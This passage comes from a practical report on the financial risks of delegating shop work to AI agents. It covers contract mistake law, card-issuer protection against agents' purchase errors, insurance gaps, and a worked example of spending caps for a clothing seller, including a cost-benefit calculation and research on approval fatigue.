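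Contract law may also release one side from a contract because of its own mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) sets out the conditions under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that hurts the side that made it, and that side must not have borne the risk of the mistake. The other side must also have known of the mistake or had reason to know, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

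Suppose the agent orders 400 coats from a supplier that has never sold the shop more than 40. The supplier arguably had reason to suspect a mistake, but it could reply that the owner accepted the risk when she let an agent place orders. Limiting the agent to 50 coats per order would cost her less than disputing the purchase.

American Express has gone furthest in promising to cover agents' mistakes. One of its representatives told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that purchases where only the agent made an error were "a new paradigm" that nobody had yet worked out. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover US credit cards. The agent must be registered with the company and must have sent it the purchase instruction that the customer confirmed, and the customer must first try to return the goods. Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, so "40 medium parkas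 for at most $6,000" would be much safer than "the best parkas".

Those terms, from spring 2026, describe the protection as still to come. In November, Kiplinger called American Express the only credit card provider offering protection against agents' wrong purchases. An owner should confirm that the protection has started and that it includes business cards, since the terms don't specify whether it does. Even then, it would cover only her agent's purchases, not the refunds the agent pays or the prices it sets.

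### Insurance

Ordinary business insurance covers these losses poorly. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and damage to other people's property, and professional liability policies cover claims that bad advice or service cost a client money. A shop that sells coats for $25 by mistake has made a bad sale, which falls into neither category. Insure Your Agent's *When your AI agent makes a financial mistake*, an unsigned guide for small firms, treats a wrong price, a wrong statement to a customer and an unauthorised order as different insurance problems.

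Some policies may also exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The clothing seller should ask her insurer in writing about each of the guide's three cases and about any AI exclusion.

She should also look at the deductible, the part of each loss that she pays herself. With a $1,000 deductible, a policy would pay nothing for a failure that her own limits had kept to $600. Insurance would be more useful for large claims from customers, which those limits don't prevent.

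### Limits for the clothing shop

The clothing seller could combine these safeguards as follows.

| Job | What the agent may do | What she does herself | Largest loss before the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Pay up to $200 each and $600 a day, only to the card that paid | Larger refunds | $600 |
| Prices | Discount by up to 20%, pausing after ten sales of an item in one night | Larger discounts | $500 on a $250 coat |
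| Stock | Draft orders of up to 50 coats | Check and send the drafts | Nothing, unless she sends a bad draft |
| Messages | Quote her returns policy word for word | Exceptions and promises of money | No fixed limit |
| Customer records | Read them | Deletions and exports | No fixed limit if it discloses private data |

A full refund for a $250 coat exceeds the cap, so she would handle it herself. If this happened several times a day, she would need either a higher cap or a different way of checking coat refunds.

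### Are the limits worth the trouble?

Limits cost time, and a small firm has little to spare. Suppose one refund task in ten exceeds the caps, and she saves nothing on it because she does it herself. Her average gain per task is then

with caps: 0.9 × (20 − 620q)

without caps: 20 − 5,020q

The caps leave her better off if the failure rate, q, is above about 0.045%, or one failure in 2,200 tasks. At a failure rate of 0.1%, she earns about $2.50 more per task with them. If she spent five hours, worth $200, setting them up, she would recover that in about eight days.

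If the agent fails only once in 10,000 tasks, the caps cost her about $470 a month, which is a lot to pay for protection against a failure with about a 3% chance of happening in any month. But she can't easily confirm that her agent is this reliable. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.045% would take about 6,700 tasks without a failure, or nearly two years. The caps are also harder to justify for jobs such as answering simple questions, where a failure rarely costs more than $100.

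If limits are too tight, an owner may switch them off and lose their protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex users, like Claude Code users, responded to frequent approval requests by switching off the restrictions or writing overly broad rules. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that sending a tired reviewer too many decisions can make an agent less safe. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents, but a sole owner has nobody to take over.

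Safeguards may also encourage people to take more risks, an effect economists call risk compensation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a better interface for overseeing agents helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. An operator who feels safer without catching more errors could easily delegate too much.

People with automated review seem to get more done with their agents. Anthropic reports that users at business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes, though they may already have been keener users. If the rates of serious harm in the flagged sessions applied to all work, people would have to do about 2.6 times as much work, far more than a 25% increase, before automated review led to as much harm as manual approval.

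Taking more risk can be sensible when the limits hold. With losses capped at $600, the clothing seller can delegate a job on which the agent fails 2% of the time and still gain an average of $7.60 a task. But she may also become less careful with customer messages, which the cap doesn't cover, or raise the cap after a few weeks without a failure. If a failure could cost $2,000, her threshold failure rate would fall from 3.2% to about 1%, and 100 tasks without a failure would not rule out a rate of 2%. She could decide at the start to raise the cap to $2,000 only after checking 300 consecutive tasks and finding no failures, which would rule out a rate above 1%.
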